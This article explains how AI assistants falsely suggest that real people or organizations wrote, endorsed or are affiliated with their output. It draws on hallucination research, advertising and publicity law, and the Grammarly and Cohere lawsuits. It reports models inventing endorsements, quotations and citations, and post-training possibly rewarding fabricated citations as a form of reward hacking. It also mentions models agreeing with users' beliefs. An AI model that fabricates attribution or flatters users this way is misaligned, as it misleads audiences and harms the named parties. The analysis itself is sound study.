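# False suggestions of endorsement, authorship or affiliation by AI assistants

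## What these false suggestions are and how assistants come to make them

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer requests in ordinary language, and many can also speak aloud or make images. Some of their output leads people to think that a real person or organization wrote it, approved it or backs it, when they had no part in it. For example, a chatbot may invent a quotation from a scientist, or put the name of a medical body on a product page when that body has no connection to the product. The subject draws on advertising and trademark law, the philosophy of language, and research into hallucination, in which a model makes up content and presents it as fact.

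In an invented example, the marketing manager of a small company that sells vitamin D capsules asks an assistant for a sales page. The draft contains the sentence "The College recommends a daily capsule for every adult." The College here stands for a real medical college, which has never recommended the capsules.

The College is the named party, meaning the real person or organization whose name, voice, logo or authority an output uses. Five terms describe what an output can do with a named party.

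- False attribution presents words or work as coming from a named party that did not produce them. The page prints a quotation that the College's president never spoke.
- Implied endorsement suggests, without saying so outright, that a named party approves of something. The page describes the capsules as "in line with guidance from the College".
- False affiliation suggests that a named party has a connection with a product, speaker or text when it has none. The College's crest sits beside the company's logo.
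- Impersonation is speaking as a named party in a way that leads the audience to think it is that party. A chat window on the page greets shoppers as the College's advice line.
- Imitation copies a named party's style without claiming to be it or to speak for it. The page borrows the dry, numbered manner of a College leaflet and signs it with the company's name.

The terms overlap, and imitation is often harmless. The sentence in the manager's draft is a false attribution because it credits the College with a recommendation the College never made.

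Several parties are involved when the model's output reaches the shopper. The AI company trains the model. The operator builds a product on it and writes its standing instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should act, calls the operator the "developer". The user talks to the assistant. The audience is everyone who receives the output, including people the user later passes it to.

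Here the audience is mostly shoppers, who never see the conversation. If the assistant adds a note under the draft advising the manager to check the claim with the College, shoppers will see the claim on the page without the note. The assistant, in turn, may not know what readers see. OpenAI points out that when a business reaches a model through the programming interface, the model has no way to determine whether a separate end user exists, or how its messages relate to what that person sees.

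### Misleading without a false sentence

The manager, being cautious, might replace "recommends" with "in line with guidance from the College". The College has published advice on diet and exercise but nothing on supplements. The new sentence is hard to fault if read literally, because the capsules don't contradict any of that advice. But a shopper will still think the College considered vitamin capsules and approved of them.

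Philosophers call this implicature, which is meaning one thing by saying another. In the example that opens the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* entry, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she replies that she has to work. She hasn't said anything about the party, but Alan takes her to mean no because he assumes that her reply bears on his question. If she does have to work but knows she is going anyway, she has misled him without lying. The shopper reasons in much the same way, assuming that a medical college's name is on a sales page because it bears on whether to buy the product.

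A speaker or writer can cancel implications of this kind. Barb could add that she might get away early. The page's writer could add that the College has published nothing on supplements, but readers would then wonder why the page mentions the College, which suggests that the page relied on the implication to sell. Other implications come from the grammar of a sentence. In "The College, a long-standing supporter of supplements, publishes advice on healthy living", the main statement is true and the false claim is in the phrase between the commas.

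The philosopher H. P. Grice's theory of implicature concerns what speakers mean, and people disagree about whether a language model means anything. Defining deception by its effect avoids that question. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define it as output that systematically induces or maintains false beliefs. They distinguish fabrication and omission from what they call pragmatic distortion, meaning statements that are technically true but mislead through framing, emphasis or implicature.

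US advertising law also considers an advertisement's effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, distinguishes express claims, which an advertisement states outright, from implied claims, which it suggests. Under the FTC's *Health Products Compliance Guidance* of December 2022, marketers are equally responsible for both. The test is the "net impression" that the whole advertisement leaves on reasonable consumers, whatever the marketer intended. In one of the guidance's examples, which resembles the vitamin page, an advertisement claims that 90% of cardiologists regularly take a vitamin supplement. The express claim is about cardiologists' habits, and the implied claim is that the product benefits the heart.

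The FTC's *Guides Concerning Use of Endorsements and Testimonials in Advertising* (2023) define an endorsement similarly, as a promotional message that consumers are likely to believe reflects the views or experience of someone other than the advertiser. An organization's name or seal can count as one. By that test, "in line with guidance from the College" is probably as much an endorsement as "the College recommends". The guides cover only advertising, so they don't apply to an invented quotation in a school essay, though that is just as much a false attribution.

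### When nobody asked for the name

The model may add a false line unasked, the operator may design it into the product, or the user may request it. In the first case, the manager typed only "Write a persuasive sales page for our vitamin D capsules" and the operator's instructions did not mention endorsements, but the model still added the false line about the College.

The explanation starts with pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. Pages that sell supplements often include the words "recommended by" followed by a medical-sounding body, and a model can easily learn that pattern. But there is no pattern to which bodies have actually recommended which products, and any one such fact may appear only once in the collection or never. The model therefore learns how endorsements are worded much better than it learns which ones are true.

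Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, put the second half of this into mathematics. They compare writing valid statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any model can do the sorting, because one can count a statement as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above a set threshold. They prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |V|/|E| − δ

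where err is the share of the model's output that is wrong, err_sort is its error rate as a sorter on an even mix of true statements and random errors, |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements that would sound plausible, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Ordinary pretraining keeps δ small. For a birthday there are 364 wrong dates to one right one, so the middle term almost vanishes. If the training data never mention a person's birthday, the sorter can do little better than toss a coin, err_sort approaches one half, and the bound on wrong output approaches one. For arbitrary facts like these, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in training. If a fifth of birthdays appear once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even when every document it learned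 from was correct.

The same paper includes a small example of false attribution. In May 2025, its researchers asked three popular chat models, without web search, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave a plausible title that Kalai never wrote and a wrong year, and two wrongly placed the degree at Harvard or MIT. Businesses can also be falsely credited with longer texts. A US court allowed news publishers to pursue claims against the AI company Cohere over invented articles under their names.

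Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant, ought to remove such errors and often does. Kalai and colleagues argue that common grading methods work against this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever p is above zero. They propose stating a confidence threshold t in the test and deducting t/(1−t) points for each mistake. A guess then scores p − (1−p)t/(1−t) on average, which is positive only when p exceeds t. At a threshold of 0.9, each mistake loses nine points.

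Their argument concerns factual questions, and applying it to sales copy takes a further step. In sales copy, the equivalent of answering "I don't know" is leaving the endorsement out. A grader who rewards persuasive copy and doesn't check with the College whether the endorsement is real will tend to mark down a draft without one.

Some evidence on citations supports this too. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions on law, science and medicine to twelve versions of openly downloadable models, some raw and some post-trained. Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations raised the rate further in the post-trained versions and lowered it in the three raw ones, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. However, the rate also rose in a raw model that Naboulsi added later. A simple program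 that measured only surface features of citations scored the post-trained output higher 86% of the time, largely because that output contained more citations.

It is still unclear whether reward in training causes the inventions. Naboulsi predicted that they would concentrate where the incentive to invent was strongest, but they did not, and simple obedience to a request for sources could produce the same figures. The models tested were also much smaller than the leading ones. Under either explanation, a brief that asks for "credibility" is risky when the assistant has no real endorsement to draw on.

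Researchers also disagree about how far training can fix the problem. *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better incentives change a model's behaviour without grounding it in fact, because a generator of coherent text has no inner state that corresponds to not knowing. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a stronger result, a proof that no language model can agree with the truth on every possible input, but contrasts it with findings that larger models are reasonably good at judging their own answers to multiple-choice questions. Kalai and colleagues answer the claim that hallucination is inevitable with a trivial counterexample, a program that never hallucinates because it answers from a fixed list and otherwise outputs "I don't know". The case for pessimism seems weaker for endorsements than for questions, because an assistant can leave the College out without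 knowing whether it recommends the capsules.

A model can produce the same false sentence for different reasons, so the sentence alone doesn't show the cause. Shi and colleagues take the claim that a supplement has strong clinical evidence behind it and describe three ways a model could arrive at it. The model may have lacked the information and produced a likely continuation, gone along with what the user seemed to believe because training had rewarded agreement, or pursued some aim such as keeping the user engaged.

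### What looking things up changes

Many assistants now fetch documents before they answer. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds relevant texts and the model drafts its answer from them, often with citations. This reduces invention but does not eliminate it, even though the model's input now includes the College's actual words. Guessing is still rewarded when the search finds nothing useful, and a model can produce a claim from its training and then cite whichever document looks closest.

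To detect this, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. An answer that still gave the original fact must have come from the model's memory. Across six small open models, this happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test. In the four larger models of the six, between 89% and 100% of these claims from memory still cited passages that no longer contained the fact. Software that checks whether a passage supports a claim did no better than chance at identifying these cases.

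Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, tested a different kind of tampering. In one example, their model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article on Ledger. When they pasted four words of that answer into a plot summary of an old Batman episode, the model cited the summary instead. Their standard model switched its citation to the planted text for 9% to 15% of claims on three sets of Wikipedia-based questions and for 3% on a set drawn from the web. Further training that rewarded correct answers did not lower these rates.

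Both experiments used doctored documents, so the percentages measure how loosely a citation can be connected to its source, not how often an ordinary reader encounters a wrong citation. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) points out a further weakness of commercial products, which may produce web addresses from memory without having opened the page.

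On the vitamin page, retrieval might find the College's leaflet on healthy eating, which lists oily fish as a source of vitamin D. The draft now reads "The College stresses the importance of daily vitamin D supplements", with a working link to the leaflet. The click would have exposed an invented leaflet, but here the manager sees the College's crest and the words "vitamin D" and accepts the claim.

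### When the operator or the user puts it there

An operator can build the false suggestion into the product. Suppose the manager uses a website that generates shop pages, and its operator has instructed the assistant to open every health page with a line of professional approval. The manager's request is as innocent as before, but the draft now begins "Approved by the College" and carries the College's crest, as does the page of every other vitamin seller who uses the tool. The manager may never see the operator's instructions and could reasonably assume that the website had checked the approval. Some real products have done something similar. Grammarly's Expert Review, for example, attached real experts' names to machine-written feedback.

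In other cases, the user asks for the endorsement: "Say the College recommends them, and add a quote from its president." The assistant writes two warm sentences and puts them in quotation marks, which under the FTC guides presents them to readers as the endorser's exact words. The assistant cannot tell from the request alone whether the manager has a signed letter from the president, has misremembered a newspaper story, or is committing fraud. If the manager had asked for a page in the style of a College leaflet, under the company's own name, the result would be only imitation, unless the layout led shoppers to think the College had produced it.

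These routes can overlap. If a manager asks for "some expert backing" without naming anyone, and the model chooses the College as the endorser, it is hard to say which of them is responsible for the false endorsement.

There are four main views of what is wrong with such a page and who should prevent it. The first is that the page wrongs the College, because nobody may use its name without permission. The second is that the page is wrong because it misleads shoppers, whether or not the College minds. The third is that whoever asks for the output and publishes it is responsible, here the manager. The fourth is that the output should disclose its origin, so that shoppers can see that a machine wrote the page and the College had no part in it.

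The views differ on whether an imitation that fools nobody still needs permission, whether a label can make up for a misleading sentence, and whether an assistant should refuse a request it cannot check. They also rest on different factual assumptions about how often assistants add such names without being asked, how readers interpret them, and whether anyone can prove afterwards where a text came from.

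## The view that a name may not be used without permission

Suppose the page for the vitamin capsules quotes the College's president by name, and every shopper correctly guesses that the quotation is invented. People who hold that a name needs permission think the page still wrongs the president, because only the president may decide what that name helps to sell, and the company never asked. Groups that represent authors and performers take this view, as do the sponsors of laws against digital replicas, which are computer-made copies of a real person's voice or appearance.

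American law has recognised a version of this view for more than a century. In 1902 New York's highest court ruled against Abigail Roberson, a teenager whose portrait a flour company had printed on thousands of advertising posters without asking her. The portrait was genuine and the posters didn't claim that she had said anything about flour, so it was hard to identify a lie. The decision was unpopular, and the next year the state legislature gave people in her position a right to sue. Lawyers now call this kind of right the right of publicity, a person's legal right to control commercial use of their name, likeness or voice.

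### Grammarly's Expert Review

The case that has most directly tested this view against an AI writing tool concerns Grammarly, which has 40 million daily users by its own figures. In August 2025 its owner, Superhuman, launched Expert Review, a feature for subscribers, who pay $12 a month. The investigative journalist Julia Angwin sued over the feature in federal court in New York on 11 March 2026. Her complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), describes step by step what subscribers saw.

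When a subscriber uploaded a draft, Grammarly said it was "finding experts to review your piece", then that it was "Applying ideas from Julia Angwin", with a short description of her career. Comments under her name, such as "Sharpen the opening", appeared beside particular passages. Clicking on a comment brought up a longer suggestion, which Grammarly described as "inspired" by the expert, and a button that inserted sample text into the draft. Other names included Stephen King, Neil deGrasse Tyson and Julie Brill, a former commissioner of the FTC.

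The technology journalist Casey Newton, in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will* (2026), tried the feature on a colleague's report of a protest. It suggested opening with sensory detail, such as "a chant echoing off glass towers", and presented the tip under the name of John Carreyrou, the reporter who exposed the blood-testing company Theranos. Newton thought the advice was bland. He also found a disclaimer, a few hundred words down a support page, that the names did not indicate any affiliation or endorsement.

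Some of the advice was worse than bland. Angwin (2026) recounts in *Why I'm suing Grammarly* that the tool took a news article about hospital websites passing health data to Facebook and proposed, under her name, a new opening about a patient called Laura, who did not exist. A reporter who followed that advice would have published a fabrication.

Superhuman had not told the experts that it was using their names. Angwin found out from Newton's article. The company first responded to the criticism by providing an email address where experts could ask to be removed, which didn't help those who didn't know they were included. On 11 March its chief executive, Shishir Mehrotra, announced that the company was disabling the feature. Times Higher Education's *Grammarly faces lawsuit over AI tool using academics’ identities* (2026) reports his defence that the tool used publicly available information,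 through other companies' language models, to offer suggestions inspired by published work. He apologised and called Angwin's legal claims "without merit". He also said that few people had used the feature and that the company had announced its withdrawal before she sued.

Angwin makes four claims, two under California law, one under New York law and one for unjust enrichment. She sues on behalf of everyone in the United States whose name Expert Review used without consent, a group she says includes at least hundreds of people. She asks for damages, the money Superhuman made from the names, and an order against further use. She also alleges that Grammarly built the tool so that customers would think the experts had taken part, but none of the four claims requires her to prove this.

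The case went to Judge John G. Koeltl. As of June 2026, Law360's page tracking the litigation, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026), listed the complaint but no ruling.

### Why it may not matter whether anyone is fooled

If Grammarly had printed its disclaimer in large type above every comment, and every subscriber had read and believed it, an objection about deception would have very little basis. Most of Angwin's objection would still apply, because Superhuman would still be charging for a product with her name in it, and she would still have no say over the advice and no share of the money.

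The company would also still benefit from the name. Newton remarks that many people would love to write like Carreyrou, while nobody is trying to write like Grammarly. John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, told Times Higher Education that Grammarly used scholars' authority "as a design choice" to make machine feedback feel more credible. Grammarly built the feature around the names, which is fairly good evidence that they were valuable, and it did not pay the people who had made them so.

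The argument concerns reputation as well as money. Angwin has spent 25 years building hers, and she can protect it only if she decides what goes out under her name. According to the complaint, a subscriber who gets a bad grade after taking "her" advice may think less of her. Some of that harm depends on the subscriber being fooled, but she loses control earlier, when the company puts her name on advice she has never seen.

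There is also the practical argument that a consent rule lets a product team know what to do before launch. A company knows whether it has asked someone for permission. It is much harder to find out whether customers have formed a false belief, and the company usually learns this after the product is on sale.

Asking permission is also feasible. Kaag recorded 30 hours of commentary on Thoreau's *Walden* for a company called Rebind, which contracts for such material and quotes it verbatim in conversations with readers. According to PC Gamer's *First Grammarly cloned me without permission* (2026), after Expert Review closed, another AI company offered $2,000 to one of the writers Expert Review had copied for permission to do the same. One offer can't establish a going rate, but it suggests that a market in such permissions could exist.

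### What the law requires

California has two versions of the right. Under the version courts developed, Angwin must show that Superhuman used her identity, that it appropriated her name or likeness to its own advantage, that she did not consent, and that she suffered injury. The other version is a statute, section 3344 of the Civil Code, which makes anyone liable for "knowingly" using a person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness without prior consent, either on or in products or to advertise or sell goods and services.

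Section 50 of New York's Civil Rights Law makes it a misdemeanour to use a living person's name, portrait, picture, likeness or voice for advertising or "for the purposes of trade" without written consent. Section 51 lets that person sue to stop the use and recover damages. If the defendant acted knowingly, a jury may also award exemplary damages as punishment.

Neither statute requires proof that anyone was fooled. They differ on knowledge, which could matter a good deal for AI assistants. California's section 3344 requires a claimant to prove knowing use, while New York's text requires knowledge only for exemplary damages. Superhuman put the experts' names into its product on purpose. But if a model invents a quotation from the College's president, unasked, and the manager publishes it believing it to be real, the manager could say under section 3344 that the use of the name was deliberate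 but the lack of consent was an honest mistake. The AI company could say that it never knew the name would appear. Zaharoff (2026), a lawyer's survey of California's new AI laws, describes a provision that stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. It is unclear whether this helps a claimant who still has to prove knowing use.

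Both states also require a commercial use. An advertisement clearly qualifies, and the vitamin page is an advertisement. Expert Review is a less familiar case because the names were inside the product. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Whose Voice Is It Anyway* (2026) describes this as identity becoming part of what a company sells. New York's word "trade" seems broad enough to cover it. Section 3344 is a little harder to apply, because its clause on using a name "on or in" something lists products, merchandise and goods but not services, and a software subscription could be a product or a service. Angwin's complaint addresses this by alleging that the names were central to the tool and that Superhuman also used them to sell access to it.

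Elsewhere, whether a name can be used without permission may depend on where the named party lives. In a New York Times essay quoted in Language Log's *Super Fakehuman grammar everything advice*, Angwin counts at least 25 states with publicity statutes. In another passage, which appears in FlowingData's *Why sue Grammarly* (2026), she complains that some states cover only advertising and some protect only celebrities. She wants a federal law.

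The New York federal court where she sued has already applied the state's statute to AI. Two voice actors, Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, took recording jobs through the freelance website Fiverr from people who turned out to work for Lovo, a company that sells synthetic voices. They allege that Lovo then made and sold clones of their voices. Lovo moved to dismiss the whole case. In July 2025 Judge J. Paul Oetken (2025), in *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, let the claims under sections 50 and 51 proceed but dismissed the federal trademark claims and most of the copyright claims, as Loeb & Loeb's *Lehrman v. Lovo Inc* (2025) reports. Copyright protects a particular recording, but the court held that it does not cover the abstract qualities of a voice or a new recording that imitates it, according to Skadden's *New York Court Tackles the Legality of AI Voice Cloning* (2025). The right of publicity can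 therefore be more useful than better-known kinds of intellectual property to someone whose voice has been cloned.

### Young v. NeoCortext and transformative use

In an earlier case, Kyland Young, a former contestant on the reality show *Big Brother*, sued NeoCortext, the Ukrainian company behind the face-swapping app Reface. The app lets users put their own faces onto people in a library of pictures and clips, which included Young without his permission.

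NeoCortext argued that federal copyright law displaced Young's claim. Copyright law does displace equivalent state-law rights. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, courts test for this by asking whether copyright covers the subject matter of the claim and whether the right asserted is equivalent to one that copyright grants. The court answered no to both questions. A television company may own the clip without owning Young's identity.

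The company's other main argument was transformative use, a defence that protects works that turn a person's likeness into something new. California's courts developed it to keep the right of publicity from unduly restricting free expression. The state's supreme court set the test in 2001, in a case about T-shirts with a realistic charcoal drawing of the Three Stooges. The court asked whether the likeness was raw material for a new work or the substance of what the artist was selling, and the artist lost. Two years later it applied the same test to a comic book that depicted two musicians as villainous half-worm creatures, and the publisher won.

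A face swap is hard to place on that scale because it removes the most recognisable part of the person but leaves the body and the scene much as they were. In September 2023 the trial judge, Wesley Hsu, refused to end the case on this ground. Loeb & Loeb's *Young v. NeoCortext Inc* (2024) explains that the company had not established the defence "as a matter of law". The federal appeals court affirmed in December 2024. It also accepted that the watermarks NeoCortext put on swapped images could plausibly count as advertising, as Bloomberg Law's *Novel AI Face-Swapping App Challenge Can Resume in Federal Court* (2024) reports. So an image that a user makes for fun may still be a commercial use by the company that supplied the tool.

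The rulings in *Young* and *Lovo*, which came early in each case, allowed the claims to go ahead but did not find that either company had broken the law.

Superhuman could try the same defence, since the comments in Expert Review were newly generated text, but the name was the one element it left unchanged. Under the 2001 decision, judges in close cases also ask whether a work's value comes mainly from the celebrity's fame. That test would count against Superhuman, because advice to "sharpen the opening" is worth very little without a famous editor's name beside it.

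### Biography, criticism and teaching

The statutes do not require permission for every use of a name. Such a rule would let politicians block biographies of themselves and novelists block bad reviews. Section 3344 exempts news, public affairs and sports coverage and political campaigns, and New York's courts exempt newsworthy material. Angwin's complaint quotes *Finger v. Omni Publications*, a 1990 decision of New York's highest court, on the purpose of section 50, but the claimants in that case lost. They were a family whose photograph a magazine had used, without asking, to illustrate an article about fertility research.

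These exemptions are sensible, but they are hard to reconcile with the theory. A biography has its subject's name on the cover, and the name is usually why people buy it. If profiting from someone's name without permission were wrong in itself, an unauthorised biography would clearly be wrong.

A defender of the view can reply that writing about people differs from supplying a product in their name. Expert Review did both at once. The Carreyrou comment had a note beneath it that his book *Bad Blood* draws readers in with vivid detail. That note would be ordinary criticism in a writing manual, and Carreyrou would have no complaint. But Grammarly also attached his name to a comment on the subscriber's own draft, as though reviewing drafts were a service he provided.

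This reply seems right, though it makes the audience relevant again to some extent, because whether a product is *about* Carreyrou or offered *as* Carreyrou depends partly on how it looks to the person using it. That person need not be fooled, since someone who pays for an "AI Carreyrou" knowing that it is a machine is still buying a substitute for him.

Teaching is usually the easier case, because a lesson in which pupils question a simulated astronomer is not trade. However, the company that sells the school its assistant is in trade, and general-purpose chatbots raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Newton points out that anyone can ask one to edit a draft "the way Casey Newton would", and it will do so without his permission or any payment to him. He thinks Expert Review was worse, because Grammarly picked out real people and sold the result as a feature, but he admits that "the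 distinction is narrower than I'd like it to be."

The distinction is still worth keeping. When a user names Newton and the chatbot returns an edit that nobody presents as his, the edit is an imitation. A permission rule that prohibited this would also stop a student from asking for a paragraph in the style of a favourite essayist, which people have always been free to attempt themselves.

### Whether "inspired by" makes a difference

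Superhuman's defence that it drew on public works addresses copyright, but Angwin's claim is about the right of publicity. Schneider, in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue*, explains that copyright concerns whether a company copied someone's creative work, whereas the right of publicity concerns whether it used someone's identity commercially without consent. A company can therefore violate the right of publicity without infringing copyright. Anyone may use ideas and techniques, and if Expert Review had offered the same tips with no names, Angwin would have had no publicity claim. The statutes have no exception for names that come with the words "inspired by".

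A better version of the defence is that naming writers gives them credit. Writers often complain that AI companies use their work without acknowledgement, so it may seem perverse to punish a company for naming its influences. Mehrotra argued roughly this on a podcast hosted by Nilay Patel, whose name had also been in the tool. When Patel asked what the company should pay for using his name, Mehrotra replied that people whose work a company uses should get attribution. The Present Age's *Sloppelgängers* quotes the exchange.

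But attribution credits people with things they did. Expert Review credited Angwin with a suggestion she had not made, to make up a patient, and it isn't clear that her work inspired it in any meaningful sense. The citation experiments described earlier showed that a model can attach a source to a claim that did not come from that source, and "inspired by" is a looser connection than a citation and harder to check. Superhuman would have a much stronger case if it had linked each tip to a passage where the named writer gives that advice, but it would probably still need permission to present the writer as one of its reviewers.

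### Laws against digital replicas

Newer laws address AI directly, but most concern voices and faces. The NO FAKES Act, which a group of US senators introduced in 2025, would prohibit AI-generated replicas of people without their consent. Angwin criticised it as too narrow in March 2026, when it was still a bill. The Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly* (2026) supports the bill but urges Congress to add express protection for authors' names. Expert Review copied nobody's voice or face, so a law confined to replicas would not have covered it.

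Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, protects a person's name, voice and likeness. It also makes people liable for distributing software whose primary purpose is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without authorization. The software rule doesn't cover names, and it would be difficult to apply to a general-purpose assistant, which has many other uses. In 2025, the Danish government proposed adding to copyright law a right against realistic digital imitations of a person's appearance and voice, with room for satire and parody.

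Some claimants want the law to cover more than names, voices and faces. The songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians have brought a proposed class action against the music generator Suno over what Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'* describes as their "identifying attributes". The Authors Guild also objects to AI-written books in the style of particular authors. Extending the law is fairly easy to justify for singers, because a voice identifies a person almost as surely as a name does. It is much harder to justify for prose, because many writers share a style, and a right to control one would give its owner power over people who had never used the owner's name.

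### The dead and organizations

Expert Review also offered advice from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who died in 1996, and the feminist author bell hooks, who died in 2021, neither of whom could have consented. Section 50 protects only living people. If the wrong is a loss of control over one's own name, it is not obvious that the dead can suffer it.

California's courts once reached a similar conclusion. The complaint cites *Lugosi v. Universal Pictures* (1979) for its account of why a name deserves protection. The heirs of Bela Lugosi, the actor who played Dracula, lost that case because the court held that only he could exercise the right. The state legislature later gave heirs their own right, now in section 3344.1 of the Civil Code, and Zaharoff reports that recent amendments let them sue over unlicensed AI-generated content. Letting heirs inherit the right to a name solves the legal problem,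 but an heir's permission is a weak substitute for the person's own. A daughter can license her father's name for a writing tool without knowing what he would have thought of its advice. For the dead, the case for a permission rule probably depends more on the family's interests and on keeping the historical record accurate than on anyone's control over their own identity.

Organizations generally have no right of publicity either. If the vitamin page quotes the College's president by name, the president can sue under section 3344. If the page says only "The College recommends a daily capsule", the College cannot sue under it, even though its reputation may be more valuable than the president's and the harm at least as great.

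The usual justification is that the right protects privacy and dignity, which a corporation doesn't have. A company with such a right could also try to use it against reviewers and competitors, who have to name the company to discuss its products. Legislatures have made exceptions. A statute that the Supreme Court upheld in 1987 lets the US Olympic Committee stop commercial uses of the word "Olympic" without showing that anyone was confused. A similar law could cover medical colleges, whose endorsements people rely on when they decide what to take. Without one, the College would have to turn to trademark or advertising law, where its case would depend largely on what shoppers are likely to believe.

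## The view that the wrong lies in misleading the audience

Suppose the College sells the vitamin company the right to print its crest on the sales page and never looks at the capsules. The College has no complaint, because it agreed to the use. But shoppers still believe that doctors have examined the product, and some buy it for that reason. People who hold the second view think this page is wrong in the same way as the page with the invented recommendation, because both leave shoppers with a false belief about what the College approves.

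On this view, anyone may use a name without asking unless the use misleads people about who made or endorses something. Much of trademark and advertising law rests on the same idea.

The best argument for this view is that people need names to talk about one another. An assistant that needed consent for every name couldn't compare two vacuum cleaners, summarise a senator's speech or tell a patient what the College's leaflet says about oily fish. A rule against misleading people doesn't have to exempt such uses one at a time, as a permission rule does, because they rarely mislead anyone. Hardly anyone who picks up an unauthorised biography, for example, thinks its subject wrote it. The view also directly explains the difference between a product about John Carreyrou and one presented as Carreyrou himself.

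The rule protects people besides the named party. Shoppers can't test a capsule at home, so they rely on bodies like the College, and every false endorsement gives them a reason to discount the true ones.

This view implies that a disclaimer every subscriber believed would have made Expert Review acceptable, however much the company earned from Julia Angwin's name. People who make a living from their names won't be satisfied with that.

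### Section 43(a) of the Lanham Act

The main US statute of this kind is the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law of 1946. Section 43(a) makes a business liable if it uses a name, symbol or false description in connection with goods or services in a way that is likely to confuse people about its affiliation with someone else, or about the "origin, sponsorship, or approval" of what it sells. This covers false affiliation and implied endorsement as well as outright false attribution, and the name doesn't have to be a registered trademark.

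A claimant must own a valid mark, meaning a name or sign that buyers use to identify where something comes from. The defendant must have used the mark in commerce without consent, in a way likely to confuse consumers about the origin or sponsorship of the defendant's goods ("likelihood of confusion"). The College could probably show all of this if the vitamin company printed "in line with guidance from the College" without asking.

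An organization that had licensed its crest could not sue over that use. The shoppers could not sue under the Lanham Act either, because the Supreme Court said in 2014 that a consumer who is tricked into a disappointing purchase cannot use it. They would have to rely on state consumer law or on the FTC, whose endorsement guides require an organization's endorsement to reflect its collective judgment. The Lanham Act therefore protects audiences only indirectly, by letting someone else sue who may not want to.

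The Act allows honest references through nominative fair use, a doctrine that lets others use a trademark to refer to its owner's goods. Perplexity, whose search product answers questions in prose with links to sources, relies on this doctrine in a dispute with the New York Times. Its *Consolidated Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendant's Motions to Dismiss* (2026) gives the usual conditions: the use must be necessary to identify the owner's product, take no more of the mark than that requires, and not suggest sponsorship or endorsement. "The College's leaflet lists oily fish as a source of vitamin D" would meet these conditions, but probably not if the College's crest appeared beside it.

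In a 1992 case, the novelist Stephen King sued over a film called *Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man*, which had little in common with his short story apart from one scene. The federal appeals court in New York held that he could stop the company from putting his name in the title, but not from saying that the film was "based upon" his story, because at least part of it was. Superhuman's "inspired by" would need a similar basis in fact.

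### Advance Local Media v. Cohere

A ruling of 13 November 2025 from the federal trial court in Manhattan appears to be the fullest application of section 43(a) to text that an assistant made up. Fourteen publishers, including Condé Nast, Forbes, Politico and the Guardian, had sued Cohere, a Canadian company that sells businesses access to a family of models called Command. Their copyright claims mostly concern real articles that Command reproduces when it retrieves documents, while their trademark claims allege that, with retrieval switched off, a user who requests a particular article will often get an invented text under the publisher's name.

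In one example from the complaint, the publishers asked Command for a Guardian article about survivors of the Hamas attack on the Nova music festival in Israel, and it produced text that confused the attack with a 2020 mass shooting in Nova Scotia. Perplexity says in its brief that the complaint contained invented articles attributed to twelve publications, and uses that number to argue that the New York Times has a weaker case.

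In *Decision and Order Denying Defendant's Partial Motion to Dismiss*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2025) rejected each of Cohere's arguments for dismissing the trademark claims. Cohere did not dispute that the publishers owned valid marks. It argued that the marks were not used in commerce, because customers buy access to a model rather than to any particular answer, and each answer goes only to the user who asked for it. McMahon found it plausible that consumers had seen the marks in connection with a commercial transaction, because the marks appeared in a free trial meant to win paying customers. She also accepted that invented articles could divert readers and subscriptions from the publishers. Cohere had also objected that it never put marks on goods to pass them off as the publishers' own. McMahon replied that the publishers alleged exactly that, and called it "a classic passing-off claim",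 which is a claim that someone sold their own goods as another's.

Cohere pointed out that the complaint described no real customer who had been confused. New York's federal courts usually estimate the likelihood of confusion from eight factors, including the strength of the mark, the similarity of the two marks, whether the products compete and how sophisticated the buyers are. McMahon held that the publishers didn't have to go through these factors, because the names in Command's answers were identical to their own. She thought confusion plausible in any case, since an ordinary user can't tell from the text that it is invented. Several publishers had also announced licences with other AI companies, which gave users a reason to assume that Cohere had one.

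Cohere's last defence was nominative fair use. It argued that Command printed the publisher's name only to identify the article the user had asked for. The publishers answered that by this logic a company could put the Chanel name on handbags that Chanel never made. McMahon agreed with the publishers. The Guardian's name can't identify a Guardian article if the text on the page isn't one.

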